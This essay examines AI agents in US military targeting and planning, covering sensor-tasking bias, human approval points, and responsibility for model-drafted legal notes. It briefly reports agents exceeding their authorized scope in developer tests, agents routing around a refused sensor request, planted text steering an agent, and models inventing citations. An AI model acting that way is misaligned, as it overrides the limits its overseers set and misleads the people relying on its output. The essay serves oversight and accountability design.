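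These functions save time, but they all depend on the first guess. Suppose an agent detects trucks at the warehouse at night and tentatively labels it an ammunition store. The agent keeps sending a drone to the gate after dark, and the network carries fewer images of the rail bridge to make room for the video. After a week, the file has hours of video of the warehouse and almost nothing on the bridge. A reviewer may conclude that the warehouse is busier, when the difference only reflects where the cameras were pointing, and nobody can check the images that the system dropped.

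An agent can also collect a lot of evidence that fits its guess without testing that guess. In this invented example, the warehouse is either an ammunition store or an ordinary haulage depot, and the initial chance that it is an ammunition store is 25 percent.

| What the drone looks for | How likely at a store | How likely at a depot | Chance of a store if the drone sees it | Chance of a store if it doesn't |
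|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks at the gate at night | 80% | 60% | 31% | 14% |
| Crews loading ordinary goods by day | 10% | 60% | 5% | 43% |

Seeing the trucks again on a night pass barely changes the odds, though that pass is the obvious follow-up to the guess. A daytime pass is a better test because one of its possible results would almost rule out an ammunition store. If the agent sees trucks on three night passes and treats the sightings as independent, its estimate of the chance of an ammunition store rises to 44 percent. But a haulage firm with a regular schedule would also have trucks there on all three nights, so the true figure is probably still close to 31 percent.

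Human analysts also look for evidence that fits their first idea. In a large headquarters, though, different people may request the drone, assign it and read the video, and any of them might ask why nobody has looked during the day. An agent that does all three can rely on the same guess at every step.

A command can test for this by replaying recorded data. It could run the agent 20 times with a first note that calls the building a possible ammunition store and 20 times with one that calls it a possible haulage depot, then count how often the agent requests the daytime pass. If it does so in 4 runs of the first set and 15 of the second, the note's wording is affecting what the agent collects. The recorded data has to include daytime video so that the replay can supply it when the agent requests it.

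### Plans and working software

Public accounts of military agents often mix plans with software that people already use.

| Program | Plan | Latest documented state |
|---|---|---|
| Thunderforge | Agents that draft and simulate large military plans, and later update them from live data | In development and testing, July 2026 |
| Agent Network | Agents that scan intelligence and offer commanders options | Launched in June 2026, with testing still to come |
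| Agents on GenAI.mil | Agents for staff throughout the department | More than 60,000 deployed by May 2026, for a largely unknown mix of tasks |
| Maven | Agents for decisions and routine processes at European Command | A tool that recommends weapons; unclear whether any language-model agent tasks sensors |

Thunderforge began in March 2025, when the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, gave Scale AI a prototype contract. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025), the unit had asked for software that could summarize planning material, draft plans and orders, and wargame courses of action. Microsoft supplies language models, and Anduril, a defence technology company, supplies Lattice, which Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* describes as a data-sharing system.

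Thunderforge's first users were to be Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, for work such as developing campaigns and allocating resources across a region. These tasks are much broader than choosing a single building to strike, although a campaign plan can influence which kinds of target get priority. Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) promised that the agents would be "always under human oversight" but did not specify what a person would approve.

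Scale AI's 2026 paper describes planning agents that are meant to take a planner's question in ordinary language, run a simulation, read the results and start further runs with different assumptions. Specialist analysts now operate these simulations, which can take days, so staffs often skip them in a crisis. Agents could therefore add a check that staffs would otherwise skip. But specialists also know when a simulation doesn't suit the question, and a planner working without a specialist may not notice, for example, that every run assumed clear weather.

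In January 2026 Scale AI reported that testing was under way at both commands, and described plans that update themselves from live sensor data as "not yet a capability". Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), written in July for NATO countries, still describes the planning agents as in development and testing, but elsewhere refers to agentic systems "already working" in US commands. Both descriptions could fit a pilot, but it is safer to rely on the more cautious one. The original plan was to extend Thunderforge to other commands if it met expectations, so an evaluator should ask what those expectations were and whether the trials met them.

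Agent Network is closer to targeting. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's new name for the Defense Department, included it in an AI strategy that Hegseth signed in January. The strategy calls for agents that support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the process of finding and striking a target. The strategy set a six-month deadline for a first demonstration by users.

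The Department of War launched its Agent Network project on 25 June with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The project builds on Palantir's command software and uses technology from Lumbra, a newer company, to coordinate the agents. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reported that the first uses would include "predictive targeting", a term that could mean anything from forecasting where a launcher will move to nominating sites before anyone has asked about them.

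According to the department, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Like Admiral Cooper's assurance about final decisions, this statement doesn't cover the earlier steps. If agents reduce thousands of findings to three options, the commander can make every decision without seeing any option the agents left out. The announcement also calls the project "warfighting AI at operational scale" but promises tests and evaluation in the future, so it is good evidence that the project has launched but not that the tool works.

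The strategy gives evaluators another reason to ask for test results. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove obstacles. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. Heavy use is a poor sign of careful review, since people who approve everything also use the system heavily. The strategy also calls for new models to be in service within 30 days of public release, so a command that meets this target will need to repeat its tests for each new model.

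The evidence is better that agents on GenAI.mil, the office platform, are already in use. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that the platform had deployed over 60,000 agents and had more than 1.2 million users. Just over 30,000 people had received training, equal to about 2.5 percent of the number of users. The agent count doesn't separate agents that carry out chains of actions from those that only answer questions. Stanley's two examples were an agent that searches US law and real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict, which a targeting officer might well consult.

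The public evidence on Maven mostly covers parts that an agent could use, such as the software that recommends weapons, which Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* calls the "AI Asset Tasking Recommender". Palantir's tools can also connect a model to actions, so a unit could probably assemble an agent that requests sensors, but it is not clear whether any unit has done so. European Command has adapted Maven as its command system, and Stanley described an agentic project with the command as a next step.

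### How small errors add up

An agent could take the following ten steps with the warehouse:

1. Notice the night traffic.
2. Guess what the building is for.
3. Search for reports.
4. Pick out the relevant passages.
5. Propose a drone pass.
6. Read the video.
7. Update the target's record.
8. Estimate how many civilians are nearby.
9. Draft the description of the target.
10. Recommend a nomination.

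Small error rates compound over a chain of steps, as they do over the statements in a draft. If each step in a ten-step chain is right 98 percent of the time, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98^10, or about 82 percent.

Checking a ten-step chain halfway through reduces the share of chains that end with an error. After five steps, 90.4 percent of chains have no error. If a reviewer then catches and corrects 80 percent of the faulty ones, that share rises to 98.1 percent, and after five more steps it falls to 89 percent.

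| Check | Chance that the finished chain has no error |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| After step 5, correcting 80% of faulty chains | 89% |
| After step 10, correcting 80% of faulty chains | 96% |
| After step 10, correcting 40% of faulty chains | 89% |
| After step 5, correcting 80%, and after step 10, correcting 40% | 93% |
| After every step, correcting 80% of new errors | 96% |
| After every step, correcting 20% of new errors | 85% |

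If reviewers catch the same share of errors at either point, a final check catches more than a midway one because it covers all ten steps. But a final check is harder, and reviewers may catch far fewer errors, because by step 10 a drone video, an updated record and a confidently worded paragraph all rest on a wrong guess from step 2. A final check also comes too late to send the drone somewhere more useful.

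The 82 percent figure holds only if errors are independent, but they may cluster in the harder cases. Suppose agents get 99.5 percent of steps right in nine cases out of ten, but only 84.5 percent in the tenth, such as a cluttered site close to houses. The average per step is still 98 percent, and 87 percent of all chains are error-free, but only 19 percent of the hard ones are. A good average can hide poor performance in the cases where an error is most likely to kill civilians.

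The reviewer's errors may not be independent of the agent's either, because someone who reads only the agent's notes will tend to miss whatever the agent missed. Some errors are also harmless, so the share of chains with a serious error will be lower than these figures imply.

The 98 percent figure may not hold for long chains. In 2026 tests by Onweller and colleagues, two models' citations became less accurate as the limit on tool calls rose. Hirsch and colleagues found that later agents copied claims an earlier agent had invented. A command should therefore measure errors over whole chains rather than single steps.

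Agents can also take steps that nobody planned. In 2026, leading AI developers disclosed cases of agents exceeding their authorized scope during tests. Per-step error rates wouldn't reveal this, because an agent can carry out an unauthorized step without making a technical mistake. Scale AI recommends testing what agents tend to do as well as what they can do. For a targeting agent, testers could refuse the agent's request for a drone and see whether it accepts the refusal or tries another route to the same sensor.

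### The case for delegating support tasks

Commanders who favour these tools usually want help with information they can't get through. General Joseph Votel, who led Centcom from 2016 to 2019, said in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his command often left a lot of information unused because it had too few analysts. Stanley recalled that when Maven began, analysts typically spent 16-hour days watching drone video. An agent that picks out two minutes worth watching may make mistakes, but so do analysts near the end of such a long shift, and commanders can't act on video that no one has watched.

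Lieutenant General David Deptula, the main planner of the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. By his standard, software can speed up analysis as long as commanders and operators still exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force.

This division is reasonable for tasks such as translating reports or counting trucks, but it is harder to apply to an agent that directs sensors. The agent never decides to strike, but it affects which sites commanders hear about and how strong the evidence looks. Scale AI, which sells these systems, calls this risk "wrong influence", meaning that a system can redirect attention or shorten deliberation even when its answers aren't wrong.

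In the same statement, Stanley claimed that Maven and a related data system had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that synchronizing targeting in Centcom's region had gone from weeks to hours. The two figures presumably measure different parts of the process. He gave no error rate for either, so the reported gains in speed don't show whether the targeting was accurate.

Faster production also means more to review. According to a report cited by Tom's Hardware, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in March that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Reviewing each one for a minute would take 17 people working without a break. A command with five reviewers could ask for fewer recommendations or spend less than 20 seconds on each.

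Vendors propose moving the reviewer from "in the loop", where a person approves each action, to "on the loop", where a person supervises the system and steps in when necessary. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post on Scale AI's site, Tadross and Jonker (2026) argue that reviewing every piece of data by hand creates a "fatal bottleneck". They are probably right about raw sensor data, but the argument is much weaker for targets. The company accepts in its longer paper that decisions about individual targets will probably still need a person, even if this slows things down.

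### Where to put the approvals

A command can require approval for every tool call, for every change in a target's status, or only for the final package. Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls per target (one search may take several) and changes the target's status three times. The last column assumes 340 targets a day, as in the early Iran campaign, and eight-hour shifts.

| Approval point | Approvals per target | Time for each | Reviewers needed |
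|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool call | 40 | 30 seconds | 14 |
| Every change of status | 3 | 10 minutes | 21 |
| Final package only | 1 | 24 minutes | 17 |

Approving every call, which looks like the strictest control, takes the fewest people in this example only because each approval is so brief. The 14 reviewers would each answer a prompt every 30 seconds for eight hours. At two minutes per call, enough time to open a report, the command would need 57 people. Waiting for approval also delays the agent. If a reviewer takes five minutes to get to each prompt, 40 prompts add more than three hours, by which time a moving target may have gone.

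Repeated prompts also tire reviewers. If 98 percent of calls are right, clicking "approve" without reading is almost always harmless, and people easily fall into the habit. If reviewers then catch only 20 percent of errors instead of 80, the share of flawless ten-step chains falls from 96 to 85 percent, only three points better than with no checks. Reviewers who see one call at a time may also miss a pattern, such as ten drone requests for the same gate and none for the bridge.

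Approving only the final package avoids constant interruptions and lets the reviewer consider the case as a whole. But by then the agent may already have moved drones and changed records, and the package can't contain evidence that the agent never looked for.

Requiring approval for changes of status is a useful compromise because other people rely on the record. Once an agent has changed a building's label from "unknown" to "ammunition store", analysts and other agents may treat the label as established. At Minab, a school ended up on a list of recommended targets because of an outdated classification. If a person has to approve the new label before it takes effect, a wrong guess is less likely to spread.

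A Scale AI paper suggests dividing tasks by whether they can be undone. Agents could redirect sensors, prioritize alerts and draft plans on their own. A person would approve operational tasking, and anything involving escalation or a physical attack would need explicit human authorization. The paper isn't entirely consistent about sensors, because in its example of a suspected threat to undersea cables, the agent only recommends which ships and aircraft should investigate.

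Redirecting a sensor also can't be fully undone. A drone can return to its old route, but it can't record what happened there while it was away, and its presence overhead may have warned the enemy.

The approvals could therefore depend on what each step changes.

| Step | Approval |
|---|---|
| Searching and reading reports | None, but the software logs every search |
| Requesting a sensor | None within set limits, such as one hour with an idle drone |
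| Requesting a second look at the same site | A reviewer first sees the agent's guess, a rival explanation and the observation that would best separate them |
| Changing a target's identity or status | A person approves before the change takes effect |
| Submitting the package | A full check against the reports |

The third row, a midway check, deals with the early guess. In the warehouse case, the reviewer would see "ammunition store", "haulage depot" and "daytime pass", and could send the drone at noon before three more nights of video are collected. The check takes a minute or two and is needed only for sites the agent wants to revisit.

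The software has to enforce these limits, because an agent instructed to ask first may fail to follow that instruction or may follow text that an adversary has planted in a document. It is safer to deny the agent permission to change a target's status until a person has approved the change. Scale AI's January paper recommends limiting agents to the permissions that each task needs, and warns that a convincing rationale can hide an error. The approval screen should therefore show the request itself: which sensor would be used, for how long, what it would stop watching, and what the agent has already looked at.

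The log should record each search and its results, each sensor request (including refused ones), any data the system dropped, and how long each approval took. If it shows 900 approvals in one shift, typically taking two seconds each, a person approved the requests but probably didn't read them.

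## Signing for text that a model drafted

A log may record that a named officer approved a target two seconds after it appeared on the screen. If the strike goes wrong, investigators will still treat that approval as a claim that the officer checked something. The content of that claim depends on which part of the target package the officer approved, and it is harder to determine when a model wrote that part.

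### What each signer vouches for

The Joint Chiefs of Staff assign the parts of a package to different people. An approval may be a signature, initials on a slide or a click. The last column of the table is an interpretation of what each approval implies.

| Part of the package | Who answers for it | What they vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and function of the target | Intelligence analysts | The reports support the description |
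| Aimpoint for a precision weapon | An analyst certified to measure coordinates | The coordinates match the intended point |
| Expected civilian harm | Trained and certified estimators | They applied the approved method to current data |
| Legal advice | Staff judge advocate | They applied the law to these facts |
| Validation | A board, with the commander ultimately responsible | The target fits the commander's guidance and the law |
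| Final prioritized list | The commander, or a delegate | The decision to act is their own |

Commanders have long signed text that other people wrote. This is reasonable because each drafter has vouched for their part, and the commander can call them to ask about it. If a model writes the target description and the analyst forwards it unread, the commander is relying on text that nobody has vouched for. Someone with the right expertise therefore has to take responsibility for each part the model wrote, and should be able to defend it without looking at the draft.

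A second opinion on a target doesn't change who is responsible for the strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want vetting by intelligence agencies to clarify the risk of a strike, and say explicitly that it is not meant to reduce or share that risk. The same should apply when a model reviews a target package.

Software permissions can help keep authorship clear. In the intelligence database described in the 2016 *Target Development Standards*, only accounts with a "responsible producer" code can create, change or delete records in the section for finished intelligence. Other users submit a request, which an authorized producer reviews. If an AI agent works through an authorized analyst's account, its guess can enter the database looking like an expert's validated finding. A command can prevent this by giving each agent its own account without the code, so a person has to accept every change.

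### A legal note for the warehouse

Suppose the assistant adds this note to the warehouse file:

> The warehouse is a lawful military objective because the enemy uses it to store rockets. No civilians work there after dark and the nearest occupied house is 300 metres away, so any incidental harm would not be excessive. The staff judge advocate has reviewed the strike and has no objection.

Under the legal test set out by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a normally civilian building must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The note's first sentence applies the first condition, but the note omits the second, which matters if the regiment has already moved its rockets. The note also presents as fact a use of the building that the reviewer considered only 25 to 50 percent likely.

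The second sentence is about proportionality, the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Applying the rule means weighing one against the other, but the note gives only a distance and describes no advantage. It also repeats an informant's claim based on two nights and doesn't account for the laundry at 180 metres.

The third sentence reports what the lawyer did, so the reviewer should ask the lawyer. The lawyer may have written, "No objection if a new image confirms the building's use and nobody lives within 200 metres." A summary that drops those conditions makes conditional advice look like clearance. The package should include the lawyer's own words and the facts the lawyer relied on.

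Checking a model-drafted note claim by claim can correct its facts, but it can't supply the officer's judgment. If an officer corrects a distance but leaves the statement that civilian harm "would not be excessive", a reader of the file can't tell whether the officer agreed with that conclusion or didn't think about it. It is safer to have the model set out the facts and the responsible officer write the sentence that judges whether the harm would be excessive.

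### Whether models write legal notes in practice

Press reports from March 2026 suggest that Maven already does some legal analysis. Booth and Milmo (2026) wrote in *AI is actively involved in the war with Iran*, a repost of their Guardian article of 3 March, that Palantir's system uses "automated reasoning to evaluate legal grounds for a strike", but they gave no source. Nine days later, the Brennan Center for Justice's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) said that the Pentagon was "reportedly" using AI to evaluate whether targeting was legal. It may have relied on the same article, so the two shouldn't count as independent reports.

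Even if the claim is true, it may not involve a language model. "Automated reasoning" often means software that applies fixed rules, and a program that compares coordinates with the no-strike list could fit the description. Such a check would be useful, but it is very different from writing a proportionality note.

CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents that describe a legal tool in Maven for deciding which intelligence the United States may share with allies. The tool includes a policy library that runs on a language model. The documents' list of Maven's capabilities doesn't include a tool for strike law, but they call the list nonexhaustive, so one may exist. Maven also lets users build their own assistants and analyse documents they upload, so a staff could probably produce a legal note without a dedicated tool.

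The US Air Force has paid for work on this task. In an interview with Federal News Network, Alex Heit of the software company VISIMO and Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at West Point, described a proof of concept to help military lawyers review target packages. According to the Potomac Officers Club, the tool was to combine language processing with computer vision. Heit said it would report that a step was right under the law and that "we verified that", then return the decision to a human. A lawyer given such an answer would have to redo the analysis to know whether to agree. It is unclear from the interview whether any unit has used the tool.

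Other evidence concerns ordinary legal work. The Air Force JAG Corps' *Navigating Large Language Models, Client Confidentiality, and Controlled Unclassified Information* predicts that military lawyers and paralegals will find more occasions to use approved models. In June 2026, the U.S. Air Force's *Leveraging AI/ML for Optimizing JAG Data, Decision Making, and Military Justice Outcomes* invited proposals for AI in military justice, contracting and civil support. The closest link to targeting is the GenAI.mil agent for guidance on the law of armed conflict.

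Together, these sources make it plausible that some legal notes in target folders contain model-written text. None shows that this is routine or identifies a strike in which it happened. An investigator should ask for the legal note's drafting history rather than assume that a model did or did not write part of it.

### What the rules require

The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. The United States has not ratified the protocol but provides advisers as a matter of policy, and Nasu called their availability to US commanders "quite phenomenal compared to other countries". A chatbot would be a poor way to meet the protocol's requirement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that even their own appendix on targeting law is no substitute for advice from the command's lawyer.

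Some commanders may have less access to that lawyer in a future war. Smith, an Army lawyer, writes in *Empowering Army Leaders* (2026) that brigade legal advisers are rarely in the forward command posts that control much of the fighting. He wants better legal training for officers so that they can act without radioing a lawyer, which might reveal their position. He concedes that this contrasts with the requirement for accessible advice. An officer who has no lawyer nearby but has an AI assistant that answers legal questions will be tempted to rely on it, though Smith does not propose using AI this way.

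Staffing decisions could add to that pressure. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers* (2026) describes the firing of the top Army and Air Force lawyers without stated cause, and a Pentagon plan to reassign military lawyers to immigration courts and federal prosecutors' offices. It is unclear how many lawyers this took from targeting staffs.

Those who plan an attack must also take feasible precautions to verify the target and limit civilian harm.

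Under command responsibility, commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A model is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime, so the doctrine doesn't automatically cover its errors. But Miller, whom Devitt cites, argues that commanders must keep enough control over autonomous weapons to prevent violations and understand what a weapon can and can't do. Requiring commanders to understand a drafting assistant in a similar way would be a modest extension of that argument.

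Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires senior officials to review whether such a weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the Brennan Center for Justice. The directive probably doesn't cover an assistant that only drafts target descriptions, because that isn't a weapon. It is less clear whether it covers a system that also connects the draft to the firing of a weapon, as parts of Palantir's platform can once an operator approves a target. A lawyer could argue that the whole chain is then a weapon system. Even so, by the Brennan Center's reading, broad human input into where and how a force uses the weapon may satisfy the test, but that would not guarantee that anyone had read a particular target package.

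More general policies cover the assistant but give a reviewer less to enforce. A 2024 White House memorandum sets safeguards for AI in national security, including testing, but lets agencies waive them if they would impede critical operations. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for removing obstacles in testing and certification. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI call for clear human responsibility and for traceability, which supports keeping a record of who wrote what. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war, holds that legal obligations bind people and can't pass to a machine, and that AI tools should support human judgment, not replace it.

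None of these rules defines how much checking an officer must do before signing text from a model. A command has to set that standard itself, or an inquiry will set it afterwards.

### Who is responsible when the text is wrong

Many officers would say the commander is responsible, which fits Deptula's standard that people keep judgment over the use of force. Making one person responsible also has practical advantages. Staff know whose decision it is, and a commander who will answer for every strike has a reason to slow down or refuse a tool they don't trust.

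A commander can hold the authority without having the means to use it. Stanley said in a sworn declaration, which Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic, that US forces had used AI to send over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in Iran within 96 hours. If one commander had approved them all in that time, without sleeping, they would have had less than three minutes for each. In reality, several people would have shared the work, and much of it would have been done in advance. But a commander who signs at anything like that rate is mostly relying on other people's checks, or on the software.

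Devitt's *Bad, Mad, and Cooked* takes its title from three explanations for civilian deaths. Armies tend to blame a few "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to judge. "Cooked apples" are good people whom the organization has put in a position where they can't decide well. Devitt expects the public to want somebody punished after a disaster, and the operator is the easiest person to find, while those who built and bought the system escape blame. Researchers call an operator who takes the blame in this way a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

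Devitt holds that people are blameworthy only if they understand the situation, are able to intervene, and are free to make the decision. Someone who received false or partial information isn't blameworthy unless they kept themselves uninformed. This excuses an officer whose assistant never retrieved the patrol's report, but not one who had the report and an hour to read it but signed without doing so.

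A critic could reply that fully excusing rushed signers gives commands a reason to rush them, since a headquarters could then avoid responsibility by cutting its review staff. A signer also still has some choices, such as refusing to sign or writing "statements 7 and 11 not checked" beside their name. But a captain who does this every night may damage their career, so these choices are realistic only if the command protects people who make them.

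Devitt proposes holding the organization responsible as well. The chapter draws on Neta Crawford, who separates genuine accidents from civilian deaths that follow from an army's rules, training and procedures. Some philosophers object that an organization can't feel guilt and so can't be a moral agent. Devitt acknowledges the objection but adopts Crawford's view as a premise without trying to prove it. The dispute may matter little to an inquiry, which can recommend changes to procedures without deciding whether an army is a moral agent.

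The developers and the officials who buy the software may also share responsibility. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, warn that a chat interface makes it hard to see which tasks anyone has tested. Operators are then likely to use the assistant for untested tasks. An officer who has seen it summarize reports well may ask it for a proportionality note, and it will write one in the same confident style. Developers can block such requests or mark them as untested. Officials can demand error rates before accepting the product, but the Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its testing.

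Suppliers can answer that they don't choose targets or control the data. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defence work in the UK, told Janes that the company's system can adapt to how far a military wants to automate targeting, within legal limits. The suppliers' argument is fair when applied to the choice to strike, but weaker for a fault that only the supplier could have known about, such as a citation display that often links to the wrong report.

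When people share responsibility, each may also blame someone else. An inquiry can avoid this by asking, for each error, who had the knowledge and the power to prevent it. If report D includes the word "likely" and the draft omits it, the person who had time to check the draft should answer for the omission. If a search setting excluded the patrol's report, the builder who chose the setting should explain it. If five reviewers had 340 packages a day, the commander who set that pace should answer for the checks they skipped. One strike can involve all of these failures, and finding one person at fault doesn't clear the others.

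### Courts and invented citations

Courts have already had to decide what it means to sign text that a model wrote. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US case from 2023, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and prepared a filing that cited court decisions that did not exist. A colleague signed it without checking them. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate, so the colleague was responsible for what he signed even though he had not done the research. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

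Such cases are now common. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It listed more than 500 by late 2025, when he was adding two or three a day. Many involve people without a lawyer, and not all ended in a penalty. The database leaves out inventions that nobody noticed. Its growth suggests that the threat of a fine hasn't stopped people from filing text they haven't checked.

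The comparison supports holding signers to a duty to check, but in court the opposing side also looks for errors. The airline's lawyers looked for the cited decisions and couldn't find them. They had access to published law, time before the ruling, and a client with an interest in exposing the error. No opposing party reads a target package. The people living near the warehouse have the strongest interest in finding a mistake, but they don't know the package exists. A court can also withdraw a ruling if it learns of an error later, whereas a strike can't be undone.

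A command can replace part of this scrutiny by having lawyers and analysts from outside the targeting cell audit random packages. Suppose 2 percent of packages contain a serious false statement and the auditors catch every one they see. If they read 20 packages a day, they would have a 33 percent chance of finding one on the first day and an 87 percent chance within five days. This could reveal a recurring fault within a week, but most of the bad packages would still go through without an auditor reading them, so the audit is an addition to the check before a strike.

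### The record an inquiry needs

An inquiry has to reconstruct what the model wrote, what the signer could see and what the signer did. The finished package contains little of this, so the software should save the rest when the model produces each draft and when the signer approves it.

| Item to save | What it lets an investigator find out |
|---|---|
| Model name, version and settings | Which tests apply to this draft |
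| Standing instructions and the full conversation | Whether someone suggested the answer |
| Search terms and the passages exactly as the model received them | Whether contrary reports reached the model |
| Every draft, including rejected ones | Whether staff kept asking until they got the answer they wanted |
| Each edit, with a name and time | Who adopted, changed or removed a statement |
| Each check, with the report consulted | Which statements a person verified |
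| Time spent on the draft and its sources | Whether a real review was possible |
| The legal adviser's own words | What advice the commander received, and on what facts |

The record of how long a draft was open can show that an officer approved it too quickly to have reviewed it. It is weaker evidence that a review took place, because a draft can stay open for 20 minutes while the officer is away.

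Edits across many drafts can show whether reviewers are catching errors. If each draft contains twelve statements and 1 percent of statements are wrong, independently of one another, about 23 of 200 drafts should contain at least one error. A staff that approved all 200 without changing a word almost certainly missed some errors.

Labels on machine-written text should show both where it came from and who has taken responsibility for it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency offers a partial precedent. Its director, Whitworth, said in June 2025 that it had begun to distribute intelligence products made without human hands, using a standard template. A template can identify a whole product, but that label is lost when an analyst copies one sentence into a target folder. Most target packages will also mix text from people and models. In an office that requires staff to run every paper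 through AI, a single "AI-assisted" label would appear on every paper and give the reader no useful information.

A label for each statement would be more useful. For statement 5 in the warehouse draft, it could read "Written by model; 'likely' restored from report D by Captain Reed, 14.10." Statement 11 might be labelled "Written by model; not checked". The software should keep these labels attached when someone copies the text, and show the unchecked ones on the approval screen. If the commander signs anyway, the record will show that they knew which statements were unchecked.

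Detailed logs can weaken legal advice, because a lawyer who expects investigators to read every question may stop asking the assistant awkward ones. Some exchanges may also be confidential. A command can store these exchanges separately and release them only to an authorized inquiry. It shouldn't leave the sole copy with the supplier, which may have its own interest in the inquiry's result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff already advise commanders who draw on several organizations for targeting work to name a single point of contact for records and accountability. That person could also make sure that the logs are kept when the model is replaced.

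An inquiry will need some information that isn't in any log. David Leslie, a professor of ethics and technology, told Booth and Milmo that people can feel detached from a strike when a machine has done the thinking. Devitt proposes adding questions about responsibility to an established method for interviewing people about difficult decisions. An interviewer could ask the officer who signed for the warehouse what they believed was inside, what would have made them refuse, and whether they felt free to refuse. It is best to ask within days of the decision, and to do so after ordinary approvals as well as disasters, because someone who knows that a strike killed civilians will remember the decision differently.
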